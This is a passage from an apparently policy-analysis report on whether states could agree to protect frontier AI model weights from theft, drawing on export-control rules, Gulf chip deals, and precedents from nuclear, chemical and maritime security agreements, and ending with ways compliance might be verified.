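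Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, are more concerned with what hostile governments might do with advanced AI. They want the United States and its closest partners to study these threats and prepare defences together, and to work with a wider circle of countries that produce and supply the technology, including a suppliers' group. Governments would need to know enough about the best models to decide when to take extraordinary measures to secure them. They list security standards and the defence of data centres among the issues to settle with the companies. Their plan treats security more as something the partners need for their own work than as a condition of sale.

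### The Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. It also required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions and easier terms for trusted buyers.

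Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of trusted status that the rule created for data-centre operators, each with its own conditions on access and security. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the rewards. Companies from close allies that met "high security and trust standards" could place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing capacity in countries around the world. Companies from most other countries that met the same security requirements could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

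These conditions applied to the companies that ran the data centres. Under a separate offer to governments, a country's basic quota would double from 50,000 chips to 100,000 if its government agreed to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. This offer was the part of the rule closest to a duty between states.

In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, ending the control on model weights and the trusted status for data centres. The rule is therefore evidence that a government could draft such conditions, but not that buyers would have met them.

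The regulation that replaced it also sets conditions, but for a different purpose. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre that later starts serving such companies.

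The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. That would press states to supervise companies on their territory, much as a duty to secure would. But the regulation protects computing power, and a data centre could know who all its customers were while leaving a model's weights easy to steal.

### The Gulf arrangements

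The Trump administration has preferred to negotiate with one buyer at a time. During the president's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to America's and to stop American technology from being diverted. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The announcement didn't describe these requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they protect model weights as well as chips.

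Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its planned size, it could be large enough to train a frontier model as well as run existing ones. The UAE would then be responsible for guarding a model as valuable as those American developers hold.

Holland & Knight reports that, under the November 2026 regulation, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. This lets Washington cut off one careless company while still supplying the rest of the country. American officials can more readily threaten one company than a whole friendly state.

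### Pax Silica and the 2023 guidelines

The main American-led group on AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. By its June 2026 summit, it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the group, said at the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

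Protection became more prominent on November 15, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to safeguarding sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give someone a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Frontier model weights appear to fit this definition, although the declaration doesn't mention them.

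The signatories called this protection "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups, including a proposed one on security and resilience. They did not agree on a security standard, inspections or penalties, and they did not promise chips to those who comply. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the five places Belfield considers essential to controlling the chip supply, did not sign, though both take part in Pax Silica.

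The next day, the Commerce Department released its new chip regulation, which named Singapore as one of five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and set separate terms for the UAE. Washington may have had good reasons to worry about smuggling, but a government deciding whether to spend money on security will notice that signing the declaration did not exempt either country from new restrictions.

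The non-binding guidelines that 18 countries announced in November 2023 contain more practical advice. They cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation, and advise developers to protect a model from people who copy its weights and from people who reconstruct it by asking it questions. Seven of the ten San Francisco signatories had endorsed them, all except India, Qatar and the UAE. The working group on security could use the guidelines as a first draft of a standard, but it would have to make them much more specific before anyone could tell whether a country had complied.

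### Secrets that allies already guard for each other

Governments already make similar binding promises in defence. The United States has what are often called general security of information agreements with many allies. Each government promises to protect the other's classified information roughly as well as its owner would, and not to pass it to a third country without permission.

The promise usually extends to companies. Before a contractor receives an ally's secrets, its own government has to approve the site and vet the staff. If the contractor loses the information, the government must tell the ally and investigate. A state can therefore already have a duty to another state to make a private company protect information. Extending the promise this way can take a long time, however. India and the United States signed an agreement on military information in 2002 but did not add an annex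 covering private contractors until 2019.

These agreements protect what one government has shared with the other. They would give Japan no say in how OpenAI guards a commercial model, because the model is neither classified nor a Japanese secret. The agreements could come to apply if governments combine companies' models with classified data, which Zelikow and colleagues expect that work on defences may require. The weights of a model trained on an ally's secrets could count as secret, and the company holding them would then have to protect them accordingly.

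For other models, allies could write an annex that treats privately owned weights as protected information when a developer stores them in a partner country. The partner would already have officials who know how to approve sites and vet staff. But the annex would cover only the copies abroad unless the supplier also agreed to be accountable for those at home.

### More places to guard

Sending models abroad creates new opportunities for theft, which conditions of supply can reduce but not remove. As an invented example, suppose a developer keeps its weights at one site, where the chance of theft is 2 per cent a year, and then puts copies at four foreign sites with the same protection. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises to 9.6 per cent a year. If strict conditions halve the risk at each foreign site, the overall chance is still 5.9 per cent, nearly three times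 the original figure. The total risk would rise with each new site even if every foreign site were better protected than the one at home.

The host government may also be a threat, since it controls the police, the power supply and the approval of local staff. A contract with the data-centre operator offers little protection against the government that licenses the operator.

A supplier can avoid some of this risk by selling chips without weights, or by keeping the weights at home and letting foreign customers use the model over the internet. Either option gives the buyer less independence, and independence may be one of its main reasons for building a data centre. If the supplier refuses to export the weights, the buyer may turn to a competitor that asks for less security.

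Many potential members have no frontier developer and host no frontier weights. Their promise to secure such models would require almost nothing of them and, for now, protect almost nothing, but it could still be worth having early. A government will accept a rule more easily before it has a powerful AI company opposing the rule, and the rule would already be in place if a developer later moved some of its work there. This is also the best argument for taking seriously Belfield's concern about compute havens, which would be much harder to deal with once they had attracted large companies.

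### Who writes the terms

Countries that buy chips and models complain that the supplier sets the conditions and can change them without asking. Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that states are divided into those allowed a dangerous capability and those that are not. He names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent the limits.

The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the complaint. They covered citizens of close allies and even the company's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI also objects that the US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it wants to see before release. If a supplier kept its security conditions secret too, a buyer could not know how to meet them or show that the supplier had treated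 it unfairly.

Chatham House accepts that siding with one superpower can benefit a middle power, but warns that it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Countries could get better terms by negotiating as a bloc with the companies. The proposal by Trager and colleagues would also give buyers more influence, because states without frontier developers would have seats on the organisation's board.

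An agreement would also apply to the supplier: the United States would need a certificate like everyone else, and could lose it if its oversight of developers was too weak. Conditions of supply, by contrast, bind only the buyer, and American developers still face no equivalent federal requirement. Buyers would find such conditions easier to accept if the United States met the same standard.

Some countries are trying to rely less on American suppliers. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans to build a fully sovereign British frontier model, and that Singapore's national programme uses Alibaba's open Qwen models. A country that can download a good enough model has less reason to accept anyone's security conditions. If Britain builds its own model, there will be another developer to protect, but Britain will also have its own reason to want a strong common standard.

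### The developers outside the club

A club of American allies and customers would leave out China's developers. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The club could make its members' models harder to steal, but a criminal group could still try to steal a Chinese company's models.

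Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one that includes it, partly because members would fear Chinese espionage. He argues that his chip agreement would still be less hostile than the export controls then in force, since China could regain access to advanced chips by proving that its developers were secure. This would work only if China wanted the chips enough to accept foreign checks, and its refusal of Nvidia's H200 suggests that it may not.

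Trager and colleagues add that if a few countries can go ahead on their own, a state that stays out has less power to block or weaken a wider agreement. The smaller group can also test the standard and correct mistakes before more countries join.

The club might even give China a reason to improve its security without joining or admitting foreign inspectors. If American and allied developers become harder to steal from, thieves may turn to Chinese ones, which would make security more valuable to China. But this pressure would grow only as Chinese developers kept more of their best models private.

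## What earlier agreements to guard dangerous materials and sites achieved

States have promised one another several times to guard dangerous materials and sites on their own territory, including those owned by private firms. These promises cover nuclear material, the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, and ships and ports. American laboratories have even helped Russia and China protect their nuclear stores. Governments were more willing to make these promises than the sceptics would expect, but it is much harder to show that security improved.

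*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons for AI from five security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the American-Russian treaties on nuclear arms, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. These mostly limit what governments themselves build, keep or sell, whereas a duty to secure is meant to prevent theft.

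### Nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in February 1987. It sets standards for protecting civilian nuclear material shipped between countries. According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), when a shipment contains the most dangerous material, only people judged trustworthy may enter the place where it is stored, and its guards must be in close contact with armed or other response forces. A party may not export nuclear material without assurances that the shipment will be protected to these standards, and it needs the same assurances before importing any from a non-member.

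None of this covered how a government should protect material that stayed at home. The parties filled that gap in 2005 with an Amendment that requires each of them to "establish, implement and maintain" a system for protecting civilian nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. Each party must pass laws, appoint a regulator and apply twelve principles as far as is "reasonable and practicable". The system should include licences, inspections and penalties, and protection should be strictest where a theft would do most harm. The regulator should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy.

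Responsibility for a state's protection system as a whole "rests entirely with that State", but the state should make sure that licence holders, such as the company that runs a power station, have the prime responsibility for carrying out the protection. An agreement on AI would also need private firms to carry out in their daily work what governments had promised each other, so the precedent is close on this point.

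The Amendment leaves the details to non-binding IAEA recommendations, which experts can revise without reopening the treaty. The same arrangement would suit AI, but the nuclear recommendations are revised slowly. The fifth revision dates from 2011, and *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) reported that a sixth was under way. A list of AI security measures would be badly out of date long before 14 years had passed.

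The treaty was also slow to take effect. The parties adopted the Amendment on 8 July 2005, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016 (OECD NEA, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*). It needed ratification by two-thirds of them, or 102 states, and was still eleven short in February 2016 (Schneidmiller, 2016, *IAEA Chief Presses for CPPNM Amendment Entry Into Force*). The United States then hosted a Nuclear Security Summit, and a document from the meeting listed eight countries that had just ratified, including Pakistan (The NEWS, 2016, *Nuclear materials*). Nicaragua supplied the last ratification a week later (Tabirian, 2016, *CPPNM Amendment to Enter Into Force Next Month*). The timing suggests that the summit brought in ratifications that ten years of ordinary diplomacy had not, because it set a date on which presidents would have to announce something.

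The United States, which had pressed for the Amendment, did not ratify it until 2015. The Senate had approved it in 2008, but Congress took seven more years to pass the changes in criminal law it required. An AI treaty that moved at the Amendment's pace would take almost eleven years to come into force.

World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* reports that 50 parties to the original Convention had not accepted the Amendment when it took effect. By mid-2025, 138 of the Convention's 165 parties had joined the Amendment, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, leaving 27 outside. South Africa, one of the more recent to join, holds highly enriched uranium and, Holgate writes, has often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security.

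Checking is the treaty's weak side. Parties must send the IAEA their laws, and they hold review conferences, the next of which is due in April 2027. They need not reveal anything that would endanger the protection of their material. One party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice over the treaty's meaning, but any state may opt out of that when it joins. (IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear plants under a different treaty, but they go to check that the government isn't diverting material to weapons. They don't test the guards.)

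Governments can ask the IAEA to send a team of foreign experts to review their nuclear security. The visits are voluntary and confidential, and more than 60 countries have hosted one since 1996, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). One team sent to Romania included experts from eight countries. They visited a power station and a fuel plant and met the police, the intelligence service and the defence ministry, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*. The visit was Romania's fourth since 1997.

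Even nuclear powers have taken part. China received a team in 2017, and one of the IAEA's visits to the United States included a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on nuclear weapons. Governments are probably willing largely because the findings are kept secret, so they can learn where their security is weak without their neighbours, voters or terrorists learning it too.

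The drawback is that other states can't tell whether the reviewed state repaired the fences. In the service's first 25 years, only 22 of its 96 reviews were follow-ups, according to the IAEA. The service is also shrinking. Holgate counted three visits in 2024, though IAEA photographs show teams in four countries that year, down from five or six visits a year before the pandemic.

There is some evidence that governments changed their laws. China says it issued regulations on the control of nuclear material in 1989, when it joined the Convention, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It is much harder to find out whether nuclear material is now more difficult to steal. The IAEA's database holds 4,626 incidents reported between 1993 and 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reports. Almost 55 per cent of the thefts took place in transport, and in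 the past decade nearly 70 per cent did. These figures can't show what the Amendment achieved, because most of the cases involve radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which the Convention doesn't cover, and states decide for themselves what to report.

Countries made the most solid progress by reducing the amount of material they had to guard. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material in 2012 and 22 in 2018. The countries that dropped off the list had shipped their material away or diluted it, often with American help and money. An AI developer can similarly delete every copy of its model weights that it doesn't need.

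Holgate, a former US ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, thinks nuclear security has since entered "a phase of regression". Most of the collective pledges from the summits are dormant, fewer donors pay into the IAEA's security fund, and none of the treaties has a way to hold violators to account. Only 24 of the 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their progress in the two years before a 2023 survey. Attention from heads of government seems to have raised standards only temporarily.

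The Convention also excludes military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. States with nuclear weapons merely recognised that guarding this material was their own responsibility. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement could be worse, because the same model can serve a company's customers and an intelligence agency. If a government could exempt a model by putting it to military use, the models most worth stealing might be the first exempted.

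AI theft also differs from nuclear theft in who the likely thief is. The parties to the Convention feared terrorists and smugglers. Few of them wanted to steal uranium from another party's power station, so they lost nothing when other parties tightened security. American and Chinese intelligence services do want what is inside each other's AI companies. The nuclear record is therefore decent evidence that rivals will promise to keep third parties out, but there is very little in it to suggest that they will help to keep each other out.

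### Security as a term of nuclear supply

Before the United States exports reactors or significant quantities of nuclear material, the buyer's government must sign a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The buyer guarantees, among other things, "adequate physical security" for the material it receives and any it produces with American equipment. These agreements are the oldest working example of the supply conditions that some now propose for AI chips and models.

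The buyers signed the agreements, but the US government was poor at checking what they did afterward. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 55 visits that American teams had made to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010. The sites met the IAEA's guidelines on about half of those visits. The agreements gave American officials no specific right to inspect the sites' security, so every visit depended on an invitation. The teams also had not returned promptly to all the sites that fell short.

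A supplier can also use its influence to press for things other than security. American talks with Saudi Arabia stalled for several years over Washington's demand that the kingdom give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel (Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). The two governments declared the negotiations complete in November 2025, but members of Congress kept arguing over whether the agreement should ban both. Enrichment can lead to a bomb, so it took priority over how well sites were guarded. In chip deals, the priority is keeping chips out of China, so a clause on protecting model weights could easily go unenforced.

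In the uranium case, the supplier at least had long-term leverage over the buyer, because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two. But a buyer with a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model whatever the supplier does.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council acted faster because it didn't have to wait for states to ratify an agreement. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to account for and secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons during production, use, storage and transport on its territory. This covers private chemical plants and laboratories as well as government stores. The measures must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution doesn't define either word.

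States had six months to report what they had done. A committee of Council members, helped by a small group of experts, reads the reports and fills in a long table for each country showing which laws it has passed. The committee has no inspectors and does not investigate suspected violations. It can put a government that wants help in touch with one that offers it.

More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have filed at least one report. Several governments complained in 2004 that 15 countries were writing law for everyone else, but most of those governments also filed reports. Many states passed new laws on exports, smuggling and dangerous materials, though a list of laws doesn't show whether laboratories keep those materials locked up. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. Holgate describes progress on the binding duties as slow and says that disputes among the Council's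 permanent members have hampered the experts' work.

A resolution on AI could copy the speed and universal reach of Resolution 1540, but it would have no existing lists to build on. By 2004, other treaties and export-control groups had already listed dangerous materials and equipment, so governments knew roughly what they had to secure. There is no such list of AI models, and any threshold would need constant revision. An AI resolution would also, in practice, concern only a handful of states. A small country with no nuclear industry still has hospitals, ports and chemical importers to supervise under Resolution 1540, whereas a country with no frontier developer and no large data centre could truthfully report that it had nothing to guard.

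### Ships and ports

The security code for ships and ports is the most encouraging precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists might use a ship as a weapon or smuggle a weapon in a container. In November 2001 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, decided to review its security rules, and the United States made detailed proposals early the next year. Governments adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code in December 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

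The code took effect so quickly partly because it is an amendment to an existing convention on safety at sea. Amendments to the technical parts of that convention take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that together own half the world's merchant tonnage, object. Governments therefore accepted the code by default, whereas the nuclear Amendment required each government to act in order to accept it, and dozens did nothing for a decade.

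The code applies to passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages, and to the ports that serve them. Private companies run most of these ships and ports. Each ship and port must have an assessment of its weaknesses, a written security plan and someone in charge of that plan. Governments approve the plans and announce which of three alert levels applies.

A ship gets its certificate from the country whose flag it flies, or from a private body acting for that country. Some flag states are lenient, since they earn fees from shipowners who can register elsewhere. The code makes up for this by letting officials in any port ask for the certificate. If it is missing, or they have clear grounds to think the ship doesn't comply, they can search the ship, delay it, detain it, expel it or refuse to let it in. They can also ask about its last ten ports of call. A shipping company loses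 money on every day of delay, so it has a reason to comply even when its flag state is lenient.

The United States extended the same pressure to foreign ports. Its Coast Guard visits them and publishes a list of countries where it does not find effective security. A ship that has recently called at one of those countries must take extra precautions to enter an American port, and may still be refused entry. This makes insecure ports more expensive to use for ships that go on to the United States. The Coast Guard can act without a UN vote or the consent of the port's country.

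Most ships and ports had approved plans within months of the deadline. Many ports that had let almost anyone walk onto the quay put up fences and began to check identities. It is impossible to say whether this prevented any terrorist attacks, because such attacks on ports and merchant ships were already rare before 2004. A certificate is also better evidence that a security plan exists than that guards are alert. The code also had gaps. For example, it does not cover fishing boats, and the gunmen who attacked Mumbai in November 2008 came by sea on a hijacked one.

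Ports had already been inspecting foreign ships for safety for two decades, so shipping had the advantage of existing officials, legal powers and an established practice of detaining unsafe ships. No country has a comparable corps of inspectors for AI developers.

Ships also have to enter foreign ports to do business. A frontier model can stay in one building while customers around the world use it over the internet, and foreign governments see only its answers. A government could still block the service, much as a port can turn away a ship. Trager and colleagues' plan to ban imports from uncertified countries would have a similar effect. But a small country that blocked the leading American or Chinese models would probably hurt itself more than the developer. In 2004 the country most eager for the rules was also one of the largest markets, and hardly any shipping line could afford to lose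 access to it. The corresponding market for AI is the United States, so the same pressure would depend on the United States wanting the rules first.

### American laboratories in Russia and China

In all these cases, governments guarded their own property or required their own companies to do so. In the 1990s, the United States also worked inside rival countries to help them guard theirs.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind huge stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Some guards were going unpaid, and some institutes had no reliable record of what they held. Material stolen in Russia could have been used in a bomb in New York, so the US government paid to improve security at Russian sites. American and Russian laboratories began working together in 1994, with the Americans supplying detectors, cameras, vaults and accounting systems. By 2006, the US government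 had spent about $2.2 billion on such work in Russia and other countries, according to the Government Accountability Office.

A separate exchange between American and Russian weapons scientists, which ran from December 1994 until 2005, dealt with the warheads themselves. It helped Russia build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of stored warheads. The Americans could not describe their own designs, but by then the scientists on both sides knew one another well, and an American could sometimes help by telling a Russian colleague that an idea wouldn't work.

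No treaty body checked the results. American teams visited sites to see that the equipment they had paid for was in place and working, but Russia kept them out of some of its most sensitive plants. The worst known smuggling cases, with seizures of nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a time, date from 1994, and no case on that scale has come to light since. The programme probably deserves part of the credit, along with the recovery of the Russian state and its ability to pay salaries. In December 2014, after relations collapsed over the annexation of Crimea, Russia ended most of the remaining joint work. Since then, outsiders have known little about how well it maintains the equipment.

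The exchange with China was far smaller. It began with an American proposal in July 1994, and both governments had reasons to agree. China wanted to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The United States worried about how well China controlled its weapons and material, and wanted Chinese help with Iran and North Korea. American scientists ran workshops in Beijing on how to design a secure store and where to place its alarms and cameras.

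In 1998 the American and Chinese sides built a model storage site at a Chinese nuclear institute. The Americans brought metal detectors, cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese provided the building, the fences and instruments for measuring nuclear material without damaging it. They planned to move on to a working fuel plant next.

Both governments took care not to give away secrets. Officials approved each topic in advance. The Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, limited where they could go in the laboratories, and coached their staff on how to answer awkward questions. One Chinese institute turned down a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests because it feared the data would reveal the size of China's past explosions. The Americans refused a Chinese request for help with the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, even though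 the request was for an old design.

An accusation of spying ended the exchange. In January 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, completed a report alleging that China had used scientific exchanges to steal the designs of American warheads. A public version followed in May. Specialists who reviewed the report disputed many of its main claims. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, with 59 offences. He was held for nine months and eventually pleaded guilty to one offence, mishandling defence information. The exchange had already ended by then, and there is no good public evidence that it had leaked anything important in either direction.

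The lab-to-lab programme between the United States and China left behind one demonstration site, a shared glossary and some personal contacts. China found the full system too expensive to install everywhere at the time. Cooperation on civilian nuclear security resumed after a long gap, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre in Beijing.

This is the closest thing to a precedent for an American effort to help Chinese developers resist theft, or the reverse, and it is only somewhat encouraging. Much of what the scientists shared was ordinary, such as cameras, locks and record-keeping. AI developers could exchange similar advice about vetting staff or controlling access to a server room without discussing their models. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at Sandia, proposes that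 the national laboratories help run unofficial AI talks with China, which would bring some of this experience back into use.

At the higher security levels, however, a helper would learn how the defences worked and where they were weak, while working for a government that wants to break in. The American teams in Russia had much less use for what they learned, since the United States already had plenty of plutonium. The politics are also no better than in 1999. Washington is accusing Chinese companies of stealing from American models, and an OpenAI engineer is facing trial over a hidden recorder, so an official who sent American security experts to Alibaba would be taking a serious career risk.

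### What went with compliance

| Arrangement | Who looks at the security | What a failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amended nuclear convention | Foreign experts, if the state invites them | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out |
| US nuclear supply agreements | American teams, by invitation | Future supplies, in principle |
| Resolution 1540 | A UN committee that reads reports | Very little |
| Ship and port code | The flag state, then officials in any port | Delay, detention or loss of entry |
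| US work in Russia | The Americans who paid for the equipment | Further American money |
| US exchange with China | Nobody; it was a joint project | Nothing |

Six arrangements are too few to prove anything, and they differ in many ways. Still, compliance was quickest and widest where a foreign official could impose a penalty on the spot, without a committee's approval. The same threat did little in the nuclear supply agreements, where the United States would have had to cut off a friendly country's fuel over a security flaw such as a poor fence. Loss of market access seems to work when the penalty is small, routine and aimed at one operator, but governments will avoid using a penalty that would cause a diplomatic crisis.

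Foreign aid worked where the obstacle was a lack of money. Russia in the 1990s had the scientists and the motive to protect its plutonium, but not the cash. OpenAI and Alibaba are not in that position. Aid might matter for a smaller country that hosts a data centre and can't afford inspectors, but the main obstacles for the leading developers are lost time and inconvenience, which another government can't easily relieve.

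Peer review was associated more with cooperation than with compliance. The countries that invite foreign experts are presumably those that already take security seriously, so their record is weak evidence of how the visits would affect a reluctant country. If a government wants to improve, though, a confidential visit from people who know the work may help it more than an inspection would.

Wasil and colleagues put proper verification first among their lessons. They contrast the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The Soviet Union violated the latter with a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people, and the West learned of its scale only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. Wasil and colleagues also say that the power to make surprise "challenge" inspections played a crucial part in the chemical treaty's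 success, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors instead checked compliance through routine visits to declared sites, including private chemical plants.

When the United States rejected a verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001, its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put companies' confidential information at risk and would not catch a determined cheat. American AI companies could make almost the same objections to foreign inspectors.

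How much verification an agreement to guard dangerous materials or technology needs depends on why states would break it. A government that hides a weapons programme does so for gain, and only inspectors looking for deception will catch it. Poor security for uranium usually results from a lack of money, skill or attention, and it endangers the government's own country first. That may be why states accepted such weak checks in the nuclear convention. AI falls between these cases, because a state that neglected its developers' security would endanger itself but might do so deliberately, to develop AI faster.

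### When the thief leaves the original behind

Nuclear security relies on the fact that stolen material is missing from the stock. If a plant should hold 100 kilograms of uranium and its staff weigh only 98, they know there is a problem, even if every camera failed. Regular stocktaking therefore backs up physical barriers. The Convention builds on this by requiring each party to have measures to locate missing material, tell the countries concerned, and help return what it recovers.

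Copying a developer's model weights leaves the original files in place, so counting the files won't reveal the theft. Unless the developer detects the copying through its logs or network monitors, it may never learn of the theft, or may learn of it a year later from the thief's products. The parts of the nuclear treaty that deal with recovery have no equivalent for AI because nobody can take back a copied file, so security depends almost entirely on prevention.

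Copying also makes it harder to tell whether an agreement is working. The IAEA's theft figures are incomplete, but a loss of material tends to leave a trace that someone can report. Copying a model may leave none, so a government could truthfully tell its partners that it knew of no theft from its developers while several copies of their best model were running abroad. States would have to judge one another by their precautions because they would be unable to see most of the results.

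Frontier AI models are easier to guard than plutonium in one respect, because they need protection for less time. Plutonium made in 1950 will still be usable in a bomb thousands of years from now, so somebody has to guard it for as long as it exists. A frontier model becomes much less valuable to a thief once better models are freely available, which has so far taken a year or two. A state that promised to protect each model only while it was near the frontier would have a strict duty that lasted a short time for each model.

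## Whether compliance could be checked without exposing the defences

An inspector who learns how a developer protects its model weights also learns something about how to steal them. This may be tolerable between friendly governments, but between rivals, each side's inspectors would report to a government whose spies could use the information.

Without inspectors, each government would have to judge the other's compliance by whether thefts come to light, and a thief who copies a file may leave no trace. Sceptics conclude that nobody could usefully check compliance with a security duty. Supporters answer that some checks reveal very little about the defences, or that a state needs little checking because it would suffer from its own negligence.

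### What a clean record proves

A foreign government could learn little from the absence of known thefts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secured developer has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in any year, that an unsecured one has a 30 per cent chance, and that 30 per cent of thefts become known. The government doesn't know which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it starts by treating the two as equally likely.

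In a given year, the chance of a discovered theft is 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 per cent if the developer is secured and 0.30 × 0.3 = 9 per cent if it isn't. The chance of no discovered theft is therefore high in both cases, at 98.5 and 91 per cent. A year without one raises the probability that the developer is secured from 50 per cent to only 0.985 ÷ (0.985 + 0.91), or about 52 per cent.

If nothing else changes, five years without a known theft would raise the probability to 60 per cent, and ten years would raise it to 69 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take 28 years, and by then the models and the thieves would have changed many times. Better detection would not help much. Even if every theft were detected, one year without any would raise the probability only to 58 per cent.

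The foreign government learns far more from a discovered theft, which cuts the probability that the developer is secured from 50 to 14 per cent. But this assumes that both kinds of developer notice the same share of thefts. A secured developer should notice a larger share, because it has better logs and more people reading them. Suppose it discovers 80 per cent of thefts and an unsecured developer discovers only 10 per cent. The yearly chance of a discovered theft is then 4 per cent for the secured developer and 3 per cent for the unsecured one. On these figures, a discovered theft is mild evidence that the developer is secured, and a clean year is very slight evidence that it isn't.

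An agreement that punished states for every reported theft would therefore put the most pressure on the developers that monitor for theft most carefully, and give them a reason to stop. Governments need some evidence about the defences themselves.

### Evidence a state can send abroad

They could get it in at least six ways, which run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | Does it exist now? |
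|---|---|---|---|
| Published laws and budgets | That rules exist and someone has money to enforce them | Almost nothing | Some laws do; detailed budgets are rare |
| Self-reports | What the state claims about its developers | Whatever the state chooses to include | Companies publish some; states don't exchange them |
| Certificate from a domestic auditor | That an expert looked inside and was satisfied | The details to the auditor, the verdict to other states | In an early form |
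| Peer review by invited experts | Whether the defences convince foreign specialists | Layout and weak points, to the visitors | For nuclear sites, but apparently not for AI developers |
| Attack test by a trusted third party | Whether a skilled team can get in | Possibly a working route in, to the testers | Within companies and under EU rules, but not between states |
| Technical proof | One precise fact about a computer system | Little else, if the equipment is honest | Mostly in research |

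A government's partners can easily read its laws, but they learn little from them about what happens inside a laboratory. Its budget can help them guess how thoroughly it enforces those laws, for example if it funds one inspector for five frontier developers.

Self-reports are more useful when their claims are specific. Nobody can disprove a claim that a country's developers take security seriously. A false claim that no single employee can copy the weights is riskier to make, because one defector or leaked document could expose it. Publishing that claim would give a thief little help, though it might tell him that he needs more than one insider.

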